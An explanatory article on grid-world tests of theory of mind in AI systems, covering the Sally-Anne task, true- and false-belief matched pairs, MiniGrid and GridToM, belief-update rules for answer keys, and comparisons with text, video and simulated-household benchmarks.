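# Grid-world tests of perspective-taking and false belief in AI systems

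## What a false-belief test is and what a grid world is

Grid-world tests of theory of mind measure whether an AI system can work out what another agent sees and believes. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use them to predict their behavior. A grid world is a simulated board of square cells on which simple agents move step by step among walls, doors and objects. In a typical test, the AI system watches one agent leave a room, watches a second agent move an object while the first is away, and then answers a question about where the first agent thinks the object is. The format combines a test that psychologists devised for young children in the 1980s with software that machine-learning researchers wrote for training agents.

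In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind", which covers many kinds of inference. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an onlooker who sees someone walk to the fridge, open it, look inside and close it, and infers that the person is hungry. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 8,000 test items for language models, includes an example that depends on language, in which a listener takes a remark about the temperature of a room as a request to shut the window. Only some of its 46 kinds of task concern false beliefs. Grid-world tests are mostly about the narrower question of who saw what and what they therefore believe.

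### The Sally-Anne task

A false belief is a belief that differs from the actual state of the world. False beliefs are useful to experimenters because they make predictions based on what a person believes differ from predictions based on where things actually are. If someone who wants milk knows where it is, an onlooker can predict where she will go from the milk's location alone. If she is mistaken about the location, the onlooker has to consider where she thinks the milk is.

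Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a puppet play for children in 1983. The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, who used it to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. It has two characters and four events:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
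2. Sally leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box. The child sees this and Sally does not.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child some questions.

The belief question is where Sally will look for her marble, and the right answer is the basket. The reality question is where the marble is now (the box), and the memory question is where it was in the first place (the basket again). Mao and colleagues describe the last two as checks that a correct answer about belief did not come about by chance. A child who missed event 3 would say "basket" to the belief question and be right by accident, but would also say "basket" to the reality question and be wrong. A child who has forgotten event 1 cannot work out what Sally remembers, and the memory question reveals this. With two hiding places, a guesser gets the belief question right half the time,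 but all three questions right only one time in eight.

Most three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble really is, rather than guessing. Psychologists call this error reality bias. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) note in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* that researchers still disagree about its cause. Young children may have no concept of a belief as separate from reality, or they may have the concept but be unable to set aside what they themselves know.

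### Why the test needs a true-belief version

A child can pass the belief question and the control questions without considering what Sally believes. The memory question and the belief question have the same answer, so a child who has followed the marble and always names its first hiding place when asked about Sally will answer every question correctly. A second story can detect this habit by using the same objects and nearly the same events, but having Sally watch Anne move the marble. Sally now has a true belief, so the right answer is the box, and a child who names the first hiding place is wrong. Two scenes that are alike except for one fact that changes what an agent knows form a matched pair.

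Researchers originally devised the true-belief story to check whether children too young to pass the false-belief version could follow the plot, as Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) explain in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* The younger children could follow it. Surprisingly, children begin to fail the true-belief story at around four, just when they start to pass the false-belief one, and they recover only at around eight to ten.

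William Fabricius and colleagues explain this by a cruder rule. On their account a child of four or five reasons that whoever doesn't see doesn't know, and whoever doesn't know acts wrongly. Nothing in the rule concerns what Sally believes, yet it gives the right answer in the false-belief story. It goes wrong in most true-belief stories because of a detail of staging. To keep the two versions parallel, experimenters usually have Sally watch the move, then step out and come back. On her return she cannot see the marble inside the box, so a child who follows the rule expects her to make a mistake. Four ways of answering the belief question then produce four different patterns:

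| Way of answering | Sally misses the move | Sally watches and stays | Sally watches, leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name where the marble is now | wrong | right | right |
| Name where the marble was first | right | wrong | wrong |
| "Doesn't see, so acts wrongly" | right | right | wrong |
| Work out what Sally believes | right | right | right |

Schidelko and Rakoczy think the older children do understand beliefs but get the true-belief question wrong because it seems odd. Everybody saw the marble move, so there is no obvious reason for an adult to ask where Sally will look. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most informative condition, one story contained two agents, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, so there was a reason to ask the true-belief question. The agent with the true belief still left and came back, so children using the crude rule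 could get only half the answers right. The children did well on both questions.

Fabricius objected that the older children had raised the average, since the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.55, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, reply that his figure includes children who failed a false-belief screening test. Among those who passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. Their reply seems strong, though they acknowledge that this analysis was formally exploratory and that both kinds of factor affected the scores. Either way, a tester needs both versions of the story, and a wrong answer to the true-belief question may be due more to the question than to the child's ability.

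### Orders of belief and levels of perspective-taking

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief because it is about the world. A second-order belief is about another agent's belief. In the story that Arslan and colleagues use, Murat leaves some chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her do this through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. Murat therefore has a true first-order belief that the chocolate is in the toy box. Ayla has a false second-order belief, because she thinks Murat believes it is still in the drawer.

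If a child is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look and says "toy box", the answer is wrong, but it could reflect either where the chocolate is or where Murat believes it is. A modified story separates the two by having Ayla and Murat's mother move the chocolate again, to the TV stand, while they are both away. Arslan and colleagues gave this kind of story to 72 five- and six-year-olds, and only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched what Murat actually believes rather than what Ayla thinks he believes, and 29% matched the chocolate's actual location.

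Perspective-taking means working out what another agent can see (level 1) or how a scene looks from that agent's position (level 2). *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic demonstration by John Flavell and colleagues. Three-year-olds sitting opposite an experimenter could say whether she saw the dog or the cat on a two-sided card (level 1). They did much worse at saying whether a picture of a turtle looked upright or upside down to her (level 2).

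In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction with a person standing in a room and a numeral on the floor. Judging whether the numeral is in front of the person or behind them is level 1, and only requires following their line of sight. Judging whether it looks like a 6 or a 9 from where they stand is level 2. The Sally-Anne task needs only level 1, because it depends on whether Sally saw the marble move.

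### Grid worlds and MiniGrid

In the simplest grid world, an agent's only actions are to move one cell up, down, left or right. Mao and colleagues describe the board formally as a finite Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule by which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The boards are small, commonly ten cells by ten, with up to four targets and up to fifty obstacles.

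Many of the tests use MiniGrid, a free software library that began at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) write in *Minigrid & Miniworld* that its first users were mainly graduate students, and that simplicity and ease of modification were the top priorities. They built it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The Farama Foundation's documentation describes the agent as a triangle with seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens or closes a door) and done.

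In *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for language learning built on MiniGrid, each cell holds at most one object, which may be a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal. An agent can stand only on an empty cell or in an open doorway. By default nothing happens at random, so a researcher can replay a scene exactly and change a single detail.

These parts are enough to stage the Sally-Anne task. A red triangle plays Sally, the protagonist, who may miss an event. A green triangle plays Anne, the participant, whose movements cause the event. Red leaves the room and the door closes. Green picks up a ball, carries it to another room and drops it. In the true-belief version, Red stays and watches. The second triangle requires an extension such as the multi-agent library Multigrid, which *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used. Some designs omit Anne. The program swaps two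 objects while the lone agent is elsewhere, and the test is whether the agent heads for the old location or the new one.

### What the tested system sees and what the agents see

A MiniGrid agent normally observes only the nearby seven-by-seven block of cells, each described by three numbers, according to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning toolkit. MiniGrid can also supply a view of the whole board. Researchers call an environment partially observable if the agent receives only part of the state, and fully observable if it receives all of it.

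In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in the grid is also the system under test, so a limited view makes its own task harder. Most false-belief tests separate these roles. The agents in the grid have limited views, while the tested system observes from outside with an omniscient view, a complete record of the scene that includes events some agents miss. A paper may therefore call its grid partially observable even though the AI system it tests could see the whole grid.

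Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, express the difference with observation functions. If *s* is the full state of the board, an agent receives ω(*s*), the part it can sense, while the observer receives *s* itself. Suppose two states, *s* and *s′*, differ only in which of two rooms holds the ball, and closed doors hide both rooms from the agent. Then ω(*s*) = ω(*s′*), so the agent's input gives it no reason to change its mind, whereas the observer can tell the states apart. However, the observer does not receive the agents' reward functions or the policies by which they choose their actions, and has to infer what it can from their behaviour.

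The omniscient view also makes the test harder, because the system must predict where Sally will look without relying on its information that the marble is in the box. With only Sally's view, it could answer correctly by reporting the last place the marble appeared.

Grid-world work of this kind is recent. In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet, a neural network that observes agents and predicts their behaviour. Work on perspective-taking in reinforcement-learning agents, which act in the grid themselves, followed in 2019. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) brought grid scenes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced GridToM for models that take in both video and text.

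## Why researchers turned from stories and video to grids

Where Sally thinks the marble is depends on whether she saw Anne move it. A belief test therefore needs a reliable record of what each agent perceived. The tested system must also be able to work this out from the scene, since otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the scene was unclear. Researchers who favour grids argue that written stories and video often fail to meet one of these needs. In a grid world, a programmed rule determines which events each agent perceives, and the walls and doors it refers to are visible in the scene.

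In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM, a set of written stories about beliefs. They separately varied where an object went and which characters had access to the move. Their question-answering program always gave the object's real location correctly, but when a character had missed the move, it got only 22% of the belief questions right. Adding a separate store of what each character had seen, heard or done raised this to 99%. A tester writing an answer key needs the same information, because a complete account of what happened does not show who believes what.

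### Written stories

Existing tests still rely mainly on text alone, according to *CoMMET* (2026), a test for models that take in more than text. Many use templates. A program fills names, objects and rooms into fixed sentences such as "Sally entered the kitchen", and can produce thousands of stories.

In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues object to this practice because templates can reveal answers through sentence structure or word position. For example, if the right answer is always the first container in the story, a system can get full marks by naming that container. That would be a shortcut, a surface pattern that lets a system answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

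Ma and colleagues also object that template stories only summarize events. "Sally entered the kitchen" omits her route, which way she faced and whether she left the door open. The reader has to assume that everyone in a room sees everything that happens there. In their own grid version, they described the board in words, listed the agents' actions and stated what the agents could observe. The model still read text, but it had to use the agents' movements and a closed door to work out what one agent had missed.

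If a story states that Sally did not see Anne move the marble, the writer has already done the perspective-taking that the test was supposed to measure. Leaving that sentence out makes the right answer depend on a convention that the reader may not share. This problem is harder to fix than repetitive wording, which a careful writer can vary.

Another problem is data contamination: a model's training data may include the items used to test it. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models 20 versions of the Sally-Anne task and 20 of a related task about containers with unexpected contents. Other researchers cited his results as possible evidence that theory of mind had emerged in the models. Ma and colleagues report that Tomer Ullman then made models fail with simple alterations to the same tasks. A small change to such a story can change the right answer. If Anne's box is glass, for instance,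 Sally can see the marble as soon as she returns, so the right answer is the box instead of the basket.

The models of 2023 are out of date, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones. Contamination is still a concern, because training data may well include the research papers that describe these tasks, and many testers have reused the original wording with few changes. Ma and colleagues point out that testers cannot check for overlap without access to the training data, which developers had not released.

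Grids reduce the risk that a model has memorised the test scenes. A program can generate new floor plans, starting positions and routes for every scene, so a particular scene is unlikely to be in any training set. But the plot is still the familiar Sally-Anne story, and a model trained on many discussions of that story could give the standard answer without following the scene. To detect this, a tester also needs true-belief scenes, where the standard answer is wrong.

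### Simulated households

Video avoids the problem of ready-made summaries because it shows events as they unfold. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first theory-of-mind test to combine video with text. It has 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects in an apartment, with an average of 1,462 frames and 36 actions each. Half of the 600 questions are about beliefs and half about goals. Each question offers two answers, neither certain, and the more likely one counts as correct.

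In one video, Emily walks into the kitchen and passes a table with a wine glass on it. She opens and closes one cabinet, then heads towards others. The accompanying text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The right answer is the cupcake, because she could have picked up the glass when she passed it, but this inference works only if she noticed the glass.

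Li and colleagues raise this difficulty in explaining why they built GridToM. They argue that one cannot tell from the video alone whether the person in an *MMToM-QA* scene really "saw" a plate. A system might therefore give a right or wrong answer for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Their objection is strongest for goal questions like the one about Emily. Many of the belief questions depend less on what the person saw. If Elizabeth wants wine and is about to open the fridge, she probably thinks there is wine inside, whether or not there is. The observer infers her belief from her goal and action, whereas in the Sally-Anne task the observer infers Sally's belief from what she saw.

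Li and colleagues also call *MMToM-QA* a "real-world" dataset, which is misleading. Jin and colleagues generated the videos in VirtualHome, a three-dimensional household simulator, partly to avoid the cost and privacy problems of filming people at home. For a further 40 videos, three volunteers controlled the simulated person, but the apartment and the body were still artificial. The simulator also records the true state of the apartment and the person's goals and beliefs, so the testers have the information they need for scoring, but the tested system may have no way to recover it from the pictures. Both *MMToM-QA* and GridToM are synthetic, and the difference between them is that perception is easier to read in GridToM.

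Results from human participants partly support the complaint. People answered 93% of a sample of *MMToM-QA* questions correctly with both video and text, 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone, where guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the video lacks some information the text supplies, because the camera view is limited and objects block the line of sight. However, the lower video-only score may not come only from difficulty telling who saw what, because closed cupboards also hide their contents from the viewer. The 93% score also shows that the full version of the test is clear enough for people.

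Two related tests also come from VirtualHome. In *BDIQA* (2024), the characters follow scripts for household chores, and the right answers to questions about the characters' desires and intentions come directly from those scripts. MuMA-ToM, which Liao and colleagues use in their experiments, has 225 episodes and 900 questions about interactions between people. It deliberately puts some information only in the video and some only in the text, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025).

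When people talk to each other, a record of what they saw is not enough to determine what they believe. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he looks there and finds nothing. If she believed what she said, she was trying to help, and if she believed the magazine was on the table, she was probably misleading him. A record of who heard what does not show which she intended, or whether Kevin trusted her. The grid version of the Sally-Anne task avoids this difficulty because it has no speech, but it therefore leaves out a common way people form beliefs.

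Other reviewers make the opposite criticism, that the household tests are not realistic enough. The 2025 survey identifies reliance on synthetic videos of homes as the tests' main limitation, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, fault MuMA-ToM for a lack of authentic data. On their view, the field needs more realism, and switching to a flat board of coloured triangles reduces it.

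### Filmed people

No simulator can supply the answers for video of real people, so researchers must rely on human judgement. *Social-IQ*, by Zadeh, Chan and colleagues, pairs 1,250 YouTube videos of social situations with 7,500 questions, such as whether a man wants to make a woman laugh. Trained students wrote the questions and answers. Two other annotators then checked each question and sent it back for rewriting if either disputed it. The work took 50 annotators 14 months. Each question has four correct answers, partly because annotators can reasonably explain the same behaviour in different ways.

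*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 168 short films with human actors. Over six weeks, 16 annotators wrote 2,335 questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and other mental states. One question is why a woman did not protect herself from a man, and the right answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him. A belief test needs this kind of fact, and viewers can pick it up from the staging, but it is a fact about a fictional character. The actress presumably knew that the man was there, so even a perfect record of her own perception would give the wrong answer.

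The answer key in *MoMentS* therefore rests on interpretation. Each question had only one annotator because resources were limited, though colleagues wrote the wrong options and flagged questions that seemed too subjective. When three people each answered 100 randomly chosen questions, they matched the key on 85% to 87% of them, and their majority vote matched it on 91%. This is good agreement for such complicated material. Where they disagreed with the key, the viewers may have missed something or the key may be wrong, but there is no record to consult. If someone disputes an answer about a grid scene, the tester can replay the scene and check, for example, whether a door was open.

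Tests based on film share the problems of tests based on text. Villa-Cueva and colleagues chose films that earlier researchers had found less familiar to language models than sitcoms such as *Friends*. In a pilot version, models that received only the question and four options still chose correctly more than half the time. For the final version, the annotation software flagged a set of options if a language model could pick the right one without the film in at least five of six attempts. The same models then scored 35% to 40% without the film, a large drop but still above the 25% expected from guessing.

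More recent projects use language models to write the questions. *EgoToM* (2025) starts with footage from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The footage shows roughly what the wearer could see, but not what the wearer noticed or thought. *EgoToM* cites the lack of accurate descriptions of mental states as a difficulty, and uses a language model to turn human narrations of the wearer's actions into questions. For *AffToM* (2026), four students compared generated questions with the videos, scored them from 1 to 5 and discarded any with an average below 3.5. These methods save labour, but the answers still depend on a person's or a model's interpretation of what people were thinking.

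The four formats have different strengths:

| | Written stories | Filmed scenes | 3D household simulation | 2D grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record of what each agent saw** | Only what the story states or implies | None; annotators judge from the film | Available from the simulator | Available from the observation rule |
| **Can the tested system read it?** | Easily if the story states it, otherwise by convention | Often, from staging and behaviour, but people sometimes disagree | Often unclear from video alone; added text helps | Yes, if the system can follow the board and has the rules |
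| **Making new items** | Easy with templates, but wording repeats | Slow; people or models write questions and people check them | A program can generate scenes and questions | A program can generate scenes and matched pairs |
| **Gaze and gesture** | Only in words | Yes, with faces and tone of voice | Mainly movement and direction of travel | Position and facing direction only |
| **Cost** | Low | High; 50 annotators over 14 months for *Social-IQ* | Moderate; no filming, but long and detailed videos | Low; short, simple animations |

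The table also shows that VirtualHome, a 3D simulator, keeps a record of what agents saw. The need for such a record therefore favours simulation over film, but not two dimensions over three. The case for a flat grid depends on its being easier to read and to vary. GridToM shows how easily a grid can be varied. Li and colleagues combined 27 maps, two sets of starting positions, two orientations and six sequences of movement, and made a true-belief and a false-belief version of each combination. This gave 1,296 scenes, or 648 matched pairs, with videos of only about 40 frames.

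### How much detail to leave out

Ma and colleagues want grids for nearly the opposite reasons to Li and colleagues. Ma's group says stories leave out spatial relations, agents' tasks and the paths agents take. Li's group lists the same three things as excessive information in video tests, and cites Ma's paper in support. Both could be right if a grid has more detail than a story and less than a video, but neither argument establishes that a grid has the right amount for measuring theory of mind.

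The reason Li and colleagues give for removing detail is that it lets a model concentrate on the main task. In other words, they want to reduce auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it targets. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, develop this reasoning most fully, although they were studying goals instead of beliefs. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a MiniGrid maze to a goal square and gave it a view of the whole board at every step. They offer three reasons for the full view:

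- The model does not have to form beliefs about hidden parts of the maze, and the researchers can calculate the best possible move from every square and compare the model's choice with it.
- The full view removes other influences on the result, including memory, the updating of uncertain beliefs, and the choice between exploring and heading for a known target.
- Language models, including the most advanced ones they tried, performed poorly with a partial view and often retraced their steps. A model that wandered might have lacked the skill to navigate or might not have been pursuing the goal, and the researchers could not have told which.

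These reasons apply only partly to false-belief tests. In the maze study, the model was the agent in the grid, so when it saw the whole grid it had nothing to be mistaken about. In a false-belief test, the tested system also sees the whole grid, so it doesn't have to search for the ball, and the tester can work out the exact answer. But the system still has to remember the order of events and track what each agent missed.

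A grid can be hard to read even when all of it is visible. Arghal and colleagues turned the maze into text in which every cell was a single token (the unit in which a language model processes text), to avoid errors caused by the way models split up words and symbols. The model still chose the best move less often as mazes grew larger and had more walls. The rules of a grid also need explaining. When Li and colleagues showed people the GridToM videos without text, they first told them that agents cannot see through closed doors. A newcomer might otherwise assume that a triangle on a flat board can see everything the viewer can. In the version with text, the text describes each agent's perspective, so GridToM, like *MMToM-QA*, uses words to supply information that is hard to get from the pictures.

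Simplification also removes many of the cues people use to read one another. Annotators for *MoMentS* marked questions that depended on facial expressions, gaze, body language or speech, and video helped models most on the body language questions. Grid designers can test mental states other than belief, but they tend to turn them into questions about who saw what. In an emotion task by Ma and colleagues, which includes no facial expressions or tone of voice, an agent either witnesses a morally significant event or misses it, and the model should predict an emotional reaction only if the agent saw the event.

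Some researchers think the move to simpler scenes is a mistake. Jaan Aru and colleagues warned in 2023 that shortcuts can arise in grids too if the scenes vary too little. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that they encouraged researchers to study theory of mind in complex, open-ended environments instead. The disagreement is partly about which mistake testers most want to avoid. A system can fail in a rich scene for many reasons unrelated to belief, and a grid removes some of them. But a simple scene may also make it easier to succeed without considering beliefs, and recording what each agent saw does not prevent that.

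## How the environment fixes what each agent sees and believes

A program computes the answer key for a grid-world test from the state of the board at each time step. An observation rule selects the part of that state that each agent perceives, and a belief update turns those perceptions into beliefs. Each question is about one agent's belief at one moment, and the answer key contains the belief that the update produces for that agent then.

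The triangles in GridToM follow scripted routes and have no beliefs that guide their movement. "The yellow triangle believes white is in the red room" means that a sensible person in yellow's place would believe this, given what the observation rule let yellow see. The reliability of the answer key therefore depends on the rules used to produce it.

### What an agent sees

A state is a list of facts about the board at one moment, such as where each agent is and whether each door is open. Hu, Li and Xu (2024), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, work on epistemic planning, in which a program searches for actions that change what agents know or believe. Their observation function, which returns the part of a state that an agent can see, has to meet three conditions:

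- Whatever the agent sees is part of the state, so it never sees something that isn't there.
- Applying the function again to what the agent sees changes nothing.
- Adding facts to an incomplete state never removes anything from the agent's view. (Closing a door does not break this condition, because it changes a fact instead of adding one.)

Designers can choose very different rules within these limits. In GridToM, Li and colleagues mask everything beyond a door once an agent closes it. An agent whose door is open sees everything outside its room. They supply each scene as three videos, one showing the whole board and one showing what each agent perceives. Some of the agents in the ToMnet experiments could see only the five-by-five block of cells around them. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (2022), agents see the whole grid but hear only what happens in neighbouring cells, so they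 have to guess what others have learned out of earshot and can guess wrong.

Testers can apply the same method to written stories once the events have been extracted from the text. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed file of rules with seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. The file also tracks which objects each agent has seen and which remarks it has heard. A language model translates the story into these actions, and a program carries out each action only if its preconditions hold.

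A small mistake in the translation can make the record wrong. In one story, David opens a kitchen cabinet, but the language model listed the cabinet as a place instead of a container. The rules do not allow anyone to open a place, so the program stopped processing the story there, and the final record listed no cabinets that David had seen. A grid generator avoids this risk because it creates the events itself.

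### How a belief changes

The first-order answers in GridToM fit a simple update rule. Let *s*ₜ(*x*) be the true location of *x* at time *t*, and let *B*ᵢ(*x*, *t*) be the location where agent *i* believes *x* to be.

- If *i* sees *x* at time *t*, then *B*ᵢ(*x*, *t*) = *s*ₜ(*x*).
- If *i* does not see *x* at time *t*, then *B*ᵢ(*x*, *t*) = *B*ᵢ(*x*, *t* − 1).

An agent believes what it sees and otherwise keeps its last belief. If *x* moves while agent *i* cannot see it, *s*ₜ(*x*) changes but *B*ᵢ(*x*, *t*) does not, so the belief becomes false.

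This update gives the wrong result when an agent looks where it remembers an object being and finds nothing. If Sally comes back and opens her empty basket, she doesn't see the marble, so the update leaves her believing it is still there. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky fixed this in 2023 with the justified perspective model, which Hu, Li and Xu build on. The model checks whether the agent would see *x* now if *x* were still where the agent remembers it. If the basket is shut, Sally wouldn't see the marble even if it were there, so she keeps her belief. If the basket is open and she doesn't see the marble, the model discards the memory and leaves the belief blank.

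A blank belief is cruder than a person's, since Sally presumably expects the marble to be somewhere else nearby. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses probabilities instead. Its agent looks for objects in a simulated household, where it cannot see what a container holds until it goes there. The program sets a container's probability to 1 if the agent finds the object there. Otherwise, it sets the probability to 0 and rescales the probabilities of the places the agent has not yet searched. With four equally likely cupboards, finding the first one empty raises the probability of each of the others from 1/4 to 1/3. In the Sally-Anne task, the question comes before Sally looks, so her belief doesn't need this kind of update.

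### What one agent thinks another believes

A second-order belief needs its own update. Let *B*ᵢⱼ(*x*, *t*) be the location where *i* thinks *j* believes *x* to be.

- If *i* sees that *j* sees *x* at time *t*, then *B*ᵢⱼ(*x*, *t*) = *B*ᵢ(*x*, *t*).
- Otherwise, *B*ᵢⱼ(*x*, *t*) = *B*ᵢⱼ(*x*, *t* − 1).

Agent *i* therefore changes what it thinks *j* believes only when *i* sees *j* see something. It then attributes its own belief about the location to *j*, instead of the true location, because *i* may see *j* looking at something that *i* cannot currently see.

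*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) illustrates this with a number in a box. Agent *a* looks in, sees a 2 and steps back. A hidden agent then lowers the number to 1. Next, *b* looks in and sees the 1, while *a* can see that *b* is looking but cannot see the number. Since *a* still believes the number is 2, *a* thinks *b* has seen a 2, although *b* believes the number is 1.

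In the same example, *b* saw *a* look into the box earlier, so *b* should now think that *a* believes the number is 1. The two-line update does not produce this belief, because *b* had no belief about the number when *a* looked. The full model produces it by first reconstructing the past as *b* believes it was, with a 1 in the box all along, and then working out what *a* would have seen in that past.

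### One GridToM scene in two versions

Each GridToM map has a corridor and three rooms. In the scene that Li and colleagues describe in most detail, the rooms are red, green and purple, and the agents are yellow (the protagonist) and white (the participant). White itself moves, rather than an object such as a marble. The first-order question is which room yellow believes white is in at the end, and the second-order question is which room white believes yellow thinks white is in.

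The two versions differ only in whether yellow closes the green door. The table shows the updates applied to each version. White always knows where it is, so its first-order belief about its location is correct.

| Event | White's actual location | Green door open: yellow's belief | Green door open: what white thinks yellow believes | Green door closed: yellow's belief | Green door closed: what white thinks yellow believes |
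|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White enters the red room and closes its door while yellow watches from the corridor | red | red | red | red | red |
| Yellow enters the green room | red | red | red | red | red |
| White comes out into the corridor | corridor | corridor | corridor | red | red |
| White enters the purple room and closes its door | purple | purple | purple | red | red |

Yellow relies on memory in both versions because white ends up behind the closed purple door, where yellow cannot see it even if the green door is open. Yellow's belief is correct in the open-door version because yellow saw white go in. Li and colleagues treat yellow's view in this version as equivalent to the omniscient view. Under their door rule, the two views differ whenever white is behind a closed door, but nothing happens there that affects the answer.

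In the closed-door version, white last saw yellow in the corridor. When white comes out, yellow has gone and the green door is shut, but white has not seen where yellow went. The second-order update does not require white to know this. White does not see yellow watching, so it continues to think that yellow believes white is in the red room.

In every row, white is right about what yellow believes. A system could therefore answer the second-order question correctly by working out yellow's belief and ignoring white. The modified chocolate story that Arslan and colleagues gave to children was meant to prevent this. For the same purpose, GridToM has extra scenes in which white is mistaken about what yellow saw.

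GridToM also includes three simpler questions about each scene: what colours the agents are, which room white entered first and which room yellow entered. Li and colleagues call these "initial belief" questions, but they test the system's own understanding of the scene, like the reality and memory questions in the Sally-Anne task. Each question about the agents' beliefs offers two answers, here red and purple, so random guessing gets half of them right on average.

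### Generating the scenes

Li and colleagues drew the 27 maps, each ten rows by seven columns, by hand in Excel. Python scripts then checked that each room was fully enclosed and that the doors were in valid places. The scripts also gave the agents colours that did not match any of the rooms, so that a question about "the red room" could not be confused with one about a red agent.

The program made GridToM's 648 matched pairs (27 × 2 × 2 × 6) from these maps by varying the agents' starting positions in the corridor, their orientations and their sequence of movements. The number of sequences, six, equals the number of ways to assign three rooms to white's first stop, yellow's room and white's second stop. Each pair has one scene with the door open and one with it closed.

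The program planned the agents' routes with breadth-first search, which checks cells in order of their distance from the agent's starting cell and finds a shortest route if there is one. Li and colleagues divided each scene into three stages and controlled the timing so that white did not leave the red room before yellow had reached the green one. They also reviewed samples by hand for problems with the layout, the movements or the accompanying story.

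This procedure varies the appearance of the scenes much more than their content. Turning an agent changes the video but not the answer, because under the door rule an agent sees the same things whichever way it faces. The plot is also the same each time, with white moving from one room to another while yellow is in the third.

### Errors in the printed answers

The scripts checked the layouts, routes and doors. An answer can still be wrong if someone attaches the wrong label to a correct scene, which seems to have happened in some of the paper's examples. Li and colleagues print four second-order questions about the red and purple rooms, each with a caption describing the events. White is right about what yellow believes in two of them, and wrong in the other two because yellow opens or closes the green door at the exact moment white checks it.

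| What white sees as it leaves the red room | What yellow does | What yellow believes | Answer by the update | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green door open | Leaves it open and sees white go | purple | purple | **red** |
| Green door closed | Leaves it closed and misses the move | red | red | **purple** |
| Green door closed | Opens it at that moment and sees white go | purple | red | red |
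| Green door open | Closes it at that moment and misses the move | red | purple | purple |

The printed answers in the top two rows are swapped. In the first row, white sees an open door and knows that yellow can see out, so white should think yellow believes it is in the purple room, but the paper gives "red". The accompanying statements of what yellow "believes" are swapped too.

The mistake probably did not affect the scoring. People who had both the video and the text got 99.9% of the second-order true-belief questions right. If the scoring key had the same reversal, people who followed the captions correctly would have scored close to zero. The mistake most likely happened when the examples were prepared for the paper, but anyone reusing GridToM should still run the update over the scenes and compare the results with the key. This takes little work because the test is rule-based.

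The bottom two rows have a subtler problem, because their printed answers are right only if white looks at the green door just once, on leaving the red room. Neither the captions nor the observation rule includes this assumption. White then walks along the corridor to the purple room, and an agent that sees everything in the corridor should notice that the door has changed. In the third row, white would see the open door and realise that yellow could watch it enter the purple room, so the answer would be purple instead of red. In the fourth, white would think yellow had seen it leave the red room but not where it went, which fits neither of the available answers.

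### What the rules assume

Apart from those two examples, the rules assume that an agent notices every event in its view and never forgets what it has noticed. People sometimes miss things that happen in front of them. A test could include inattentive agents, but the scene would have to show that they were not paying attention, which is hard to do when an agent is drawn as a triangle.

What an agent can see in GridToM also depends on whether doors are open, not on lines of sight. An agent in the far corner of a room can see the whole corridor if the door is open, whereas a real person standing there would see only a narrow part of it. This rule makes the answer easy to compute, but it conflicts with ordinary experience. People who watched the videos without the text sometimes got the open-door scenes wrong even after hearing the rules.

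Liu and colleagues write that the design lets the test focus "purely" on separating perspectives and reasoning about beliefs. This seems too strong, because a system can reason well about beliefs and still give the wrong answer if it misjudges what agents can see. In another test, *MMToM-QA*, Yi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it used their fixed file of rules, but 74.9% when it had to write the rules itself. They attribute the gap to difficulty in working out how the simulated world operates rather than to a failure of theory of mind.

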